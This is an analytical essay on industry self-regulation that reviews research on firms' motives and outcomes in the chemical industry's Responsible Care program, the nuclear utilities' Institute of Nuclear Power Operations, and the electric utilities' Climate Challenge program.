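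Most of the 1990 members were in Responsible Care because they already belonged to the association when it adopted the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* follows American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Among plants whose owners took part in the program, 89 percent belonged to firms that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5 percent of other plants. The traits King and Lenox found therefore partly describe which firms had joined a lobbying organization years earlier. In 1989 those firms had to choose between accepting the codes and giving up their membership.

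Some evidence suggests that cost affected which firms joined. In their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reason that the pollution code added little expense for a firm that the law already required to cut hazardous air pollutants, so such a firm might as well join for the publicity. They found that firms with a higher share of these pollutants in their emissions were more likely to be members. In their work on pollution, however, the same measure clearly predicted membership in only one version of the analysis, so the effect may not be very reliable.

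They found even less sign of pressure from neighbors. If local pressure had led firms to join, plants in poorer and less educated areas, where residents may have less influence on companies, should have been less likely to take part. The differences were small and inconsistent in direction.

### What members did about pollution and accidents

If membership changed how firms ran their plants, members' emissions should have improved faster than those of comparable firms. King and Lenox measured how a firm's emissions changed each year relative to the level expected for its size and line of business. They compared members with non-members, and also tracked the same firms or facilities as they joined or left. A negative number means membership was associated with slower improvement.

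| Comparison, 1990 to 1996 | Firms | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Members with non-members | −0.045 (statistically significant) | −0.021 (statistically significant) |
| The same firm or facility in and out of the program | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

The unit is the standard deviation of plants' emissions around their predicted level. The first figure is modest, about a ninth of the typical variation in firms' yearly changes. The second comparison removes lasting differences between firms, such as an unusually dirty product, but it depends on the small number of firms that changed their membership status. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the program slowed members down, though they are more confident that it did not speed them up.

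The toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was less than 2 points higher. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Staying out would then have put firms at a disadvantage, and membership would have given them some shelter from pressure to clean up.

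Such a comparison can mislead if the firms that join already differ from those that don't. A company that finds it hard to reduce its pollution may join to get help, which makes the program look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem by looking at a firm's other plants. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, which makes the program's pollution code cheaper for Dow to accept. All of Dow's plants then enter the program, including one in Louisiana that the officials have no influence over. Any change at the Louisiana plant is therefore more likely to be an effect of membership than a cause of it.

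An early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants, found that membership had no significant effect on pollution. The likely effect ranged from a 2 percent reduction in members' pollution per employee to a 12 percent increase. The final version covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program. Average pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset about four years of that decline.

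Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not set out to explain this result, but they mention that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that firms may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Either would be symbolic participation, and the second would be a particularly bad form.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, counted the accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members' plants were also larger and dirtier. After adjusting for such differences and for firms' choice to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants,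 a reduction of 69.3 percent.

That estimate implies that without the program, members would have had more than four accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That is a large gap to explain by the kinds of firms that joined, and the result is only weakly significant. Matching each member's plant with similar plants outside the program gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller figure seems safer to rely on, and it would still mean that the program prevented some accidents.

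Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by the cost of each improvement. A plant can prevent many accidents through closer attention from managers, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Fewer accidents also lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the federal database, so a firm might gain nothing financially by releasing less of them. On this account, members made only the improvements that paid off, as cost-benefit calculation predicts when nobody checks compliance.

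But legitimacy pressure would also have led members to focus on preventing accidents. The industry had created the program because of an accident, and the chief executives who met to discuss the program knew that the next explosion would embarrass them all. They had less reason to fear a slow solvent leak that nobody had heard about. Firms also didn't need a collaboration to make these savings.

### What one firm's accident cost the others

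If companies share a reputation commons, an accident at one should harm its competitors. Barnett and King tested this with the share prices of 735 firms that had chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for plant accidents and kept 92 that injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated how much the five-day change in other firms' share prices differed from what the wider market would predict.

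Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then fell to almost nothing. For a company worth $10 billion, that would have been a rise from $30 million to $110 million per accident. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent on average over the whole period, which is about as much as other firms lost per accident in the late 1980s.

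Similar losses occur in other industries. Barnett and King cite a study in which one drug company's recall reduced the value of 50 competitors by 1 percent. In the car industry, a recall by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than the company making the recall. The chemical data also show a change over time. Investors had always treated an accident as bad news for the industry, but Bhopal made them react more strongly to each later one.

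The improvement after 1989 came from accidents at members' plants, which did less damage to other firms than before. Barnett and King attribute this to communication. The first part of the program required firms to tell local people about the risks and to plan for emergencies with them. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had lost many of his fears, although he still thought it ludicrous to expect nothing would ever go wrong. People who already know that a plant can have a fire, and have seen how the company would respond, learn less from a fire when it happens.

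Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this remains an inference. Much else changed around 1990. The government had begun to collect emissions figures for individual plants, and Congress had passed its new accident rules. People may also have started to forget Bhopal, though Barnett and King found that including the time since the disaster added nothing to their analysis. The difference between members' and non-members' accidents is the best reason to credit the program, because a new law for the whole industry would not obviously reassure investors about members' plants in particular.

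These findings can be reconciled with the pollution studies if the program mainly changed what people knew and felt about chemical plants, since it could then calm investors without reducing emissions. The reassurance may have been warranted, given the evidence that members had fewer accidents. But an industry can improve its reputation faster than it can upgrade its equipment, and King and Lenox had already warned that a trade association, unlike a fishing community protecting its stock of fish, can serve its members by changing perceptions instead of fixing the underlying problem.

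Barnett and King's most important result for explaining why firms join is that members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members when an accident happened at another firm's plant. Membership instead protected other firms from the effects of a member's own accidents, whether or not those firms had joined. This benefit was almost purely collective, so by Olson's logic it should have given firms little reason to join.

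### Why members stayed

In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) used ten years of data on the chemical industry to compare two explanations for why firms participate. Firms might want a benefit available only to members, or they might want to maintain an institution that benefits the industry generally. Under the first explanation, a firm should do better inside the program than a comparable firm outside it, whereas under the second, the program's survival should benefit members and nonmembers alike. Lenox found evidence for the second.

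This shows what members were maintaining, but not why a particular firm would pay to maintain it rather than leave that to others. Barnett and King acknowledge that their study does not resolve the question either.

In his 2003 paper, Lenox argues that large companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed in Responsible Care because so much of the industry's reputation was theirs, and because the program would probably have collapsed without them. If membership mainly stops a firm's accidents from hurting others, DuPont gained little directly from its own participation. It benefited from other firms' participation, and had to stay to keep them in the program.

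That reasoning works for a handful of companies. Lenox also cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which members stay because each fears that its own departure would end the program and bring on regulation. With 130 to 160 members, though, a medium-sized adhesives manufacturer could hardly believe that the program would end if it left, so something else must have kept such firms in.

The association's other services may have given firms a reason to participate in Responsible Care. Members received help with lobbying and public relations and could learn from one another's practices, and a firm that wanted to drop the codes had to give up these benefits. Olson described a similar arrangement in farm organizations that tied membership to insurance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's figures are consistent with this explanation. An otherwise average plant had a 40 percent probability of participating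 if its owner had belonged to the association before the program existed, compared with 7 percent if not.

If the services were valuable, it is hard to explain why Lenox did not find that a member-only benefit sustained the program. Perhaps the services did not need to be worth much. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article about Lenox's research in the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, reports that participation came with few costs. A company that assessed itself and faced no penalty for slow progress could remain a member without spending much beyond its dues, so a small advantage would have been enough reason to stay.

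Habit would produce the same figures. Participating in one year raised a firm's probability of participating in the next from under 2 percent to 91 percent. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger attribute this to the initial costs of joining and the bad impression that leaving might make. A sociologist could add that after enough years nobody in the company asks whether to renew. The data do not show whether firms stayed for the services, to avoid the awkwardness of leaving, or out of habit.

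Peer pressure is the most direct form of legitimacy pressure in this case. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading firms pressed those of lagging firms to adopt the codes. The association considered embarrassment its most effective tool. Chemical companies also buy heavily from one another, and large ones could use their purchases as leverage over small suppliers. Barnett and King caution that, apart from a few anecdotes, nobody has observed firms punishing one another in this way.

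Statistical evidence also suggests that firms in the same line of business tended to make similar decisions about joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant was about 20 percentage points more likely to be in the program if it belonged to a line of business where participation was one standard deviation above average. They allow that firms may have felt pressure from competitors that had joined, or that something about the line of business may have made the program attractive to all of them.

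Peer pressure did little to reduce pollution. King and Lenox expected it to work best on the worst performers, who were giving everyone else a bad name, but found no sign that it had made members improve faster. It may well have been strong enough to keep firms in the association but too weak to make them pay for changes to their operations, since it was far easier for a chief executive to attend a meeting and sign a form than to replace a plant's equipment.

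Protection from liability is another plausible motive for dirty firms. Lenox suggests that companies in the most polluting industries joined for this protection and made little effort afterward. Barnett and King's results do not rule this out, because they tested whether members were safer from the effects of other firms' accidents, while a legal defense matters after a firm's own accident. Lenox and Jennifer Nash also compared four trade association programs covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. One program attracted dirtier firms and another attracted cleaner ones, and the programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. This is what one would expect if polluters join programs that are unlikely to expel them.

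Roughly nine in ten firms stayed out of Responsible Care. They tended to be small or to make few chemicals, which is consistent with firms weighing their stake in the industry's reputation against the cost of membership. Most people could not tell one chemical company from another, so they were unlikely to ask a small one whether it was a member. Legitimacy pressure seems to have been strong among the executives who met every quarter and weak almost everywhere else.

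Some clean firms may even have avoided the program to protect their reputations. Lenox mentions that some Wall Street analysts considered its members' managers overly conservative, a label that a small, aggressive company would not have wanted. He suspects that a few firms reduced their pollution on their own and stayed out because joining would have associated them with worse polluters.

### Outside certification

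By the late 1990s, industry leaders were publicly admitting that the program's results had been disappointing. The association had introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the review did not measure emissions or look for legal violations. In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, which covered headquarters as well as plants. Members must renew the certificate every three years.

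Vidovic and colleagues attribute the reform partly to growing regulation. Once the law required most of what the codes required, the program no longer set its members apart, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. According to Barnett and King, academic studies showing that the program had not reduced pollution also contributed to a change of leadership, after which the association disciplined some members for lax behavior. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that gives his research with Lenox a direct role in the reform.

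King and Lenox had argued that the program needed informed outsiders, so certification was close to what they had recommended. Certification does not appear to have worked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of their paper, compared 821 plants owned by members and non-members from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions, although the 2013 draft had reported a decline. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

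One reason may be that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and checking its progress toward them, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A firm with a well-documented system could pass even if its plant polluted heavily. A more favorable possible explanation for the accident result is that members had already taken the precautions that paid for themselves, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's work suggests, so auditors found less to correct.

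Certification could also have been used to test why firms belonged. It made membership more expensive, and it made the program less useful to firms using it as cover. If polluters had joined for cover, many should have left between 2002 and 2007, while firms that belonged because of their peers should have stayed and paid for the audits. But in their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues classified each plant as a member or a non-member for the whole period, which suits a study of emissions but leaves out firms whose membership changed.

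## Nuclear utilities and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Ten years before Responsible Care began, American nuclear utilities set up a much stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects and rates its members' plants, and the worst rating raises a plant's insurance premium. Responsible Care, by contrast, had no real sanctions for most of its history for members that ignored its codes. INPO membership is voluntary, yet according to INPO, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged continuously.

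### From the accident to the institute

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Barnett and King, writing in 2008, cite a study that found electric utilities' shares fell as a group after the accident. Regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant by then. In April 1979, the utilities' trade association formed a committee of eight senior executives to coordinate the response, according to a National Academies volume.

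President Carter meanwhile appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the commission's October report recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. The utilities formally established INPO in December, and INPO's *Our History* presents this as a response to the commission.

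However, the idea was older than the report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the transcript of a public meeting in March 1980 between INPO's founders and the federal regulator. William Lee, the president of Duke Power and INPO's first chairman, told the commissioners that many in the industry had seen the need for such a body in April and May 1979. He admitted that until then utilities had equated safety with complying with regulations.

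By the day of that meeting, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had paid their dues. Others had told Lee by telephone that their money was coming, and no company had refused. INPO divided its $11 million budget for 1980 among the companies by points, at about $39,000 a point. Each company was charged one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. A company with a single reactor owed about $97,500. One with six reactors at three sites owed about $273,000, or $45,500 per reactor.

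Small companies thus paid about twice as much per reactor as large ones. By Olson's logic they should have left the cost to the large companies, but they joined just as readily. One reason may be that the group was small enough for Lee to know who hadn't paid, which makes it what Olson calls an intermediate group. The dues were also trivial compared with the cost of an accident. The utilities were then planning insurance that would pay up to $2 million a week for replacement power, and a single-reactor company's annual dues equaled about eight hours of payments at that rate.

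### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

Dues were the smallest obligation that INPO members took on. INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he modeled its plant evaluations on inspections he had helped set up in the Navy. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a team of six to eight people would spend one or two weeks at a plant, examining its management, training, maintenance, operating practices, emergency plans and physical condition. He wanted each team to include an employee on loan from another utility, who would see good and bad practice elsewhere and bring that experience home. INPO still works this way. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, reports a staff of 300 plus about 60 people on loan.

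The teams compare each plant with what INPO's founders called benchmarks of excellence. These describe the best practice found anywhere in the industry, so they rise as the best plants improve. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, warned the founders that self-regulating industries tend to protect the lowest common denominator. Basing the benchmarks on the best plants makes that harder, although the utilities' own chief executives sit on INPO's board.

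When evaluators find a serious gap, they document it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant until it is closed. INPO also gives each plant a rating. In 1980 Wilkinson expected the evaluations to become public, and Lee said that every utility he had talked to would publish its own. But later presentation slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describe INPO's reports as confidential. Confidentiality presumably makes plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes, and it keeps a written list of hazards away from plaintiffs' lawyers. It also means that the public has to rely on INPO's own account of how well it works.

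Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference in which utilities' chief executives see their plants ranked from best to worst. An executive near the bottom has to sit through this in front of peers who understand the ranking and might suffer if that executive's plant has an accident.

Between evaluations, INPO circulates lessons from equipment failures and operating errors. Wilkinson had visited ten sites by March 1980 and found that everybody knew about shared technical problems such as cracked pipes but knew much less about how other plants were run. Operators already had to report certain events to the NRC. INPO and a second industry body, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, planned to review all these reports and decide which held lessons for others. For each report that did, every utility would have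 to report what it had done in response, and INPO's evaluators would check this at the plant. INPO now also writes its own reports on events, with recommendations for other plants.

If a utility resists, INPO's formal follow-up can go as far as the company's board, changes of executives, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown, according to slides from CSIS. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the first detailed account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, argues that INPO's persuasion works partly because a utility that refuses to act can expect the matter to reach the NRC, which can order a plant to close.

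INPO gained some of this authority only after the utilities joined. According to the same slides, some members challenged it during its first five years, until senior executives, after a review, gave it more power and demanded more accountability from members. Joining in 1980 was therefore a smaller commitment than membership later became, and some early participation may have been symbolic.

### What the insurance policies say about membership

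The utilities own a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes a rating agency's judgment that NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for nuclear utilities in the United States. An operator that lost its coverage from NEIL would have trouble finding another insurer.

The founders intended from the beginning to connect this insurance with INPO. As planned in 1980, the policy would cover the cost of replacement power, at an estimated premium of $1.7 million per reactor per year. Payments would begin six months after an accident and could reach about $156 million over two years. One executive told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he could be billed for another utility's accident, so he wanted to be sure his colleagues were as good as he was. But lawyers had advised against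 requiring INPO membership to buy the policy, on antitrust grounds, and the founders postponed the connection.

The operator of the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, files its property insurance with the NRC. Wilson submitted the policy that began in October 2001 (*Nuclear Insurance Protection*, 2002), and Clark submitted the one that began in April 2014 (*Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, 2015).

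| South Texas Project, primary property policy | 2001–02 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $1,323,600 | $4,785,000 |
| Maximum cover for one accident | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Most the operator could be billed for losses at any insured plant | $6,618,000 | $47,850,000 |

The last row shows part of what an accident at one utility could cost the others. If an accident elsewhere had exhausted NEIL's funds in 2014, the owners of the South Texas Project could have owed ten times their annual premium, even if they had done nothing wrong. The rating agency AM Best notes that NEIL has never used its power to charge members in this way.

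Both policies also require the operator to tell the insurer within five business days if INPO suspends or cancels its membership. If the insurer does not hear in time, the policy ends automatically. An operator that meets the deadline avoids automatic termination, but NEIL's board can still cancel its policy, as it can any policy, with 60 days' notice.

The 2014 policy also requires an operator to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium if INPO places its plant in category 5, the worst rating. The policy does not state the amount, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is large enough to change a utility's behavior. A utility may care more about its insurer learning of the rating than about the premium.

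Insurance is therefore not strictly a member-only benefit, but it gives operators a strong reason to stay in INPO, because one that lost its membership could also lose its cover. It explains less well why utilities joined, since most had paid their dues before the insurance was available, when its link to INPO was only planned. Some may have joined because they expected the link, but Lee did not think INPO depended on it. He told the commissioners that their own reaction would affect a utility's ability to raise money, and that this was enough pressure.

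### Shared fate and shame

The founders' own explanation was that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," Lee said, in a remark Barnett and King quote from Rees. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry's commitment to INPO likewise comes from recognizing that one utility's actions affect all the others.

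This looks like cost-benefit calculation, although a utility that stayed out would also have shared the benefit. Free riding was harder here than in chemicals for two reasons. First, with only about 64 eligible companies, the NRC and lenders would easily have noticed a single absence. Second, everybody would have worried about the utility that stayed out, because an accident at its plant would have harmed the others as much as one at a member's plant. In that respect, the utilities resembled the ten imaginary firms that could prevent a law only if all of them joined.

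The utilities also hoped for lighter regulation. Lee suggested that the NRC might one day accept INPO's accreditation in place of its own checks, as it already accepted an engineering society's code for equipment. He complained that one plan the NRC was considering would take an estimated 13,000 person-years. The utilities later got part of what they wanted, though the NRC continued to inspect and license plants. INPO accredits their training programs, and Gallier reports that the NRC reviews the process annually to confirm that it satisfies the federal training rule.

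Wilkinson's inspections are a good example of normative pressure. He brought a practice and the standards behind it from the Navy to the utilities, and many of the people who run nuclear plants also served on nuclear submarines. NEI Nuclear Notes' *CNO Summit Diary* (2013), a trade association's blog about a trip to the damaged Fukushima plant, calls the utilities' chief nuclear officers a "special fraternity" who regard their responsibility for safety as sacred. A trade association can be expected to flatter its members, but the ranking at INPO's conference would have little effect on executives who did not care what the others thought of them. Rees considers these shared values so important that he calls the system communitarian regulation.

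INPO's main achievement was to attach practical consequences to such disapproval. A chief executive who knows little about reactors may refuse a plant manager's request for maintenance money, but refusing is harder after seeing the plant near the bottom of the ranking. If the executive still refuses, INPO may contact the board, and the executive's job may be at risk. A category 5 rating also raises the company's insurance bill. Executives who care about their peers' respect will probably act when they see the ranking, and those who care only about money or their careers have reason to act when their job or the insurance bill is at stake.

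A chief executive who fixes a plant after a bad ranking may be ashamed or may be worried about the consequences, so the case cannot show how much each motive contributed. The sequence of events does suggest which mattered more at each stage, however. The utilities joined within a few months, when INPO had no ratings or insurance penalties to threaten them with, most likely because they feared another accident and the regulator's reaction. Peer pressure probably had more influence on what they did as members, because INPO's demands grew over the years while the memory of Three Mile Island faded.

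Participation does appear to have become substantive. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These improvements also save money. Jeff Place, the INPO executive in Gallier's interview, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. As with accident prevention in chemical plants, members may have been most willing to make the changes that saved them money.

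### A case without outsiders

Because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members, so they cannot say how safe the plants would have become without it, especially as the NRC was also making many changes after the accident. Some of the best evidence about motives in the chemical industry came from studying which firms stayed out, and researchers cannot do the same for nuclear utilities.

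Conditions were also unusually favorable for collaboration. In slides published by CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, former INPO head James Ellis lists several differences between the nuclear industry and others. A single accident had transformed the nuclear industry. Utilities ran essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. They also served separate regions and competed little, so a utility could share an embarrassing report with another without risking the loss of customers to it. Ellis adds that medicine, oil refining, and oil and gas exploration have all looked into creating a similar body.

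New reactor companies offer a current test of how much these conditions matter. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Oklo, another of the nine, hoped to join that year. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, said these companies hesitate because they question anything that does not contribute directly to profit and have not yet seen what INPO can do for a plant's reliability.

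The newcomers also have secrets to protect, because they compete for investors with different designs. Gallier reports that INPO has been drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of INPO, gives them other reasons for caution. He argues that the large utilities control INPO and have little wish to welcome new competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

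These companies are an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison group. Most have no plant to evaluate, and many of their founders come from technology firms rather than the Navy or the utilities, so they have less to gain from INPO and feel less pressure from its members. Their decisions as they approach operation will be more informative. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower joined in July. If the others follow only when they need insurance, that will be evidence of calculation, whereas joining earlier, as they hire experienced nuclear operators, would make professional norms the more likely explanation.

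## Electric utilities and the Climate Challenge program

Climate Challenge was an American program that asked electric utilities to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 1994 and 2000. It was not a safety program, and its members did not inspect one another. But many eligible utilities did not join, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which INPO's complete membership rules out. The members' signing dates are also on record, so researchers can study whether utilities that joined at the start differed from those that joined later, and what each group did afterwards.

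### A deal without penalties

In 1993 President Clinton announced a plan to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Power plants were the country's largest source of carbon dioxide emissions. On Earth Day 1994, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and the heads of the utilities' trade associations signed a memorandum that set up Climate Challenge. According to *Climate challenge program*, a conference paper from the utility American Electric Power, each utility would sign its own agreement with the Department of Energy, report its progress every year and review the results with the department.

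The utilities chose what to promise. *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009) lists six kinds of pledge that the department accepted. A utility could promise to cut its emissions below their 1990 level or just to contribute to an industry initiative. The city-owned utility in Los Angeles promised to cut a total of 7 million tons by the end of the decade. Its plans included phasing out fuel oil and promoting electric lawn mowers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DWP, Other Utilities Agree to Cut Harmful Emissions*.

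A utility faced no penalty for missing its target, and it could leave at any time "without penalty and without being subject to remedies at law or equity". The department was not much stricter in the successor program. GAO's *Climate Change*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that the department had no written policy for dealing with participants that fell behind.

Both the department and the industry said openly that they hoped to avoid legislation. The department wrote on its website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". In 1996 Tom Kuhn, president of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, said the industry would continue its voluntary programs while opposing government mandates.

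Accounts differ on how serious the threat of legislation was. Delmas and Montes-Sancho write that utilities were particularly worried because the administration was looking into tradable emission permits. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, says that utilities knew any regulation would target them first and wanted the program to succeed. But Heo and colleagues think binding limits were unlikely in the near term because Clinton's energy tax had already failed, which agrees with Lyon's view of the government's voluntary programs. The bargain was clearer in Germany, where industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent and the government signaled in return that it would not impose an energy tax.

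Members could expect benefits such as good publicity, technical help and possible credit for their emissions cuts under a future law. But Congress underfunded the program, and the department struggled to provide what it had promised.

### What the pledges cost

Utilities signed 124 agreements under the program, some of which covered several companies. The White House's *Ongoing U.S. Domestic Programs* counts more than 600 partner utilities, which produced 71 percent of the carbon emissions from American electricity in 1990.

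Most utilities that joined the Climate Challenge program promised little that they weren't already doing, according to *Reported "Reductions," Rising Emissions* (2001), a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). NRDC reviewed more than a quarter of the agreements and found only four utilities that had promised to bring their total emissions back to the 1990 level or lower. Others promised to run their nuclear plants normally or keep maintaining their coal plants.

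Utilities could also report reductions by comparing their emissions with those of a hypothetical alternative. Texas Utilities, for example, pledged to continue operating its Comanche Peak nuclear plant. It assumed that without the plant it would have burned lignite, a particularly dirty coal, and reported a reduction of 19.4 million tons for 1999. Florida Power and Light's parent company reported reductions of 18.3 million tons that year, although its emissions had risen by 24.9 million tons since 1990. Nuclear plants accounted for about 70 percent of the reductions the industry reported for 1999. The industry's actual emissions rose by about 20 percent between 1990 and 1999.

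NRDC was campaigning for mandatory limits, so it had reason to emphasize the program's failures, but it took its figures from the companies' filings and government statistics. Power Partners, an industry initiative, credits Climate Challenge with eliminating 237 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2000. That total is hard to interpret because companies could choose what to measure their reductions against.

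Joining therefore cost most utilities little. Membership can show that a utility had some reason to take part, but not whether that reason was strong enough to make it spend much money.

### Who signed early and who signed late

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which together emitted 75 percent of the electricity sector's carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2000. They counted 62 utilities as early joiners because those utilities signed at an official ceremony in March 1995, which Vice President Al Gore attended. The early joiners had spent more than a year negotiating the program's rules with the Department of Energy. Another 21 utilities joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined.

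In the first of the study's two stages, Delmas and Montes-Sancho used each utility's characteristics in the previous year to estimate how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out. They measured political pressure mainly by the League of Conservation Voters' score, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. Each utility received the average score for the states where it operated. They also recorded how much each utility spent on cases before regulators, such as requests to raise its rates, and whether it belonged to the Edison Electric Institute. They measured visibility by whether the utility was among the four largest electricity sellers in a state.

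| Characteristic | Early joiners compared with non-joiners | Late joiners compared with non-joiners | Early joiners compared with late joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political pressure (voting score) | 0.015 (1%) | −0.004 (not significant) | 0.019 (1%) |
| Regulatory expenses | 0.078 (10%) | −0.048 (not significant) | 0.126 (5%) |
| Trade association membership | 0.881 (1%) | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.790 (5%) |
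| Visibility | 1.045 (1%) | −0.189 (not significant) | 1.233 (1%) |
| Spending on air pollution controls | 0.083 (1%) | −0.072 (1%) | 0.155 (1%) |
| Number of subsidiaries | 0.885 (1%) | 0.385 (1%) | 0.500 (1%) |

A positive coefficient means that the characteristic made a utility more likely to be in the first group named than in the second. The percentages are significance levels, and a lower one means stronger evidence. The coefficients are easier to understand as odds. Belonging to the trade association multiplied a utility's odds of joining early, rather than never, by about 2.4. A voting score 20 points higher multiplied the odds by about 1.35. Regulatory expenses one standard deviation above average raised the odds by about a quarter, but the evidence for this is weaker.

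Political pressure, regulatory expenses, trade association membership and visibility did not predict late joining. But late joiners had more subsidiaries than non-joiners, ran more efficiently, depended less on fossil fuels and had spent less on air pollution controls.

With only 21 late joiners, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. For example, the estimate for trade association membership is so imprecise that membership could have doubled the odds of joining late or cut them by 40 percent. The last column of the table is more convincing because it shows that early and late joiners differed by more than chance would easily explain.

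Many of the late joiners were not very late, either. *Climate challenge electricity utility voluntary actions to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*, a paper by staff of the Energy Department and a consulting firm, reports that utilities had signed 114 agreements by February 1996, less than a year after the ceremony. Only about ten more followed. Seven of the 18 agreements that Delmas and Montes-Sancho count as late were signed at the end of 1995, and a utility may have signed then only because its lawyers took longer.

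### What members did about their emissions

In the second stage, Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared the utilities' carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity between 1996 and 2000. Members and non-members already differed before the program, which was also a problem in the chemical studies. To account for this, they replaced each utility's actual membership with its probability of joining, estimated in the first stage, and tested whether utilities with a higher probability had lower emissions. They also adjusted for fuel mix, the age of the generating equipment, mergers and other differences.

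Estimated emissions for early joiners were 0.486 tons per megawatt-hour lower than for non-joiners, a statistically significant difference. Estimated emissions were 0.194 tons higher for late joiners than for non-joiners, and 0.055 tons lower for participants as a whole, but neither difference was significant. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners took part substantively and late joiners symbolically, and that the program as a whole did not reduce emissions.

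The result for early joiners is too large to be a plausible effect of the program. The average American utility emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996, so a reduction of 0.486 would have left it with 0.204, a fall of 70 percent. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe this as a decrease of 14.1 percent, which is the 70 percent spread evenly over five years. Nearly half the utilities in their sample were early joiners, so if these had cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by close to 70 percent, the industry's average would have dropped sharply. According to NRDC's figures, it fell by less than 2 percent between 1990 and 1999.

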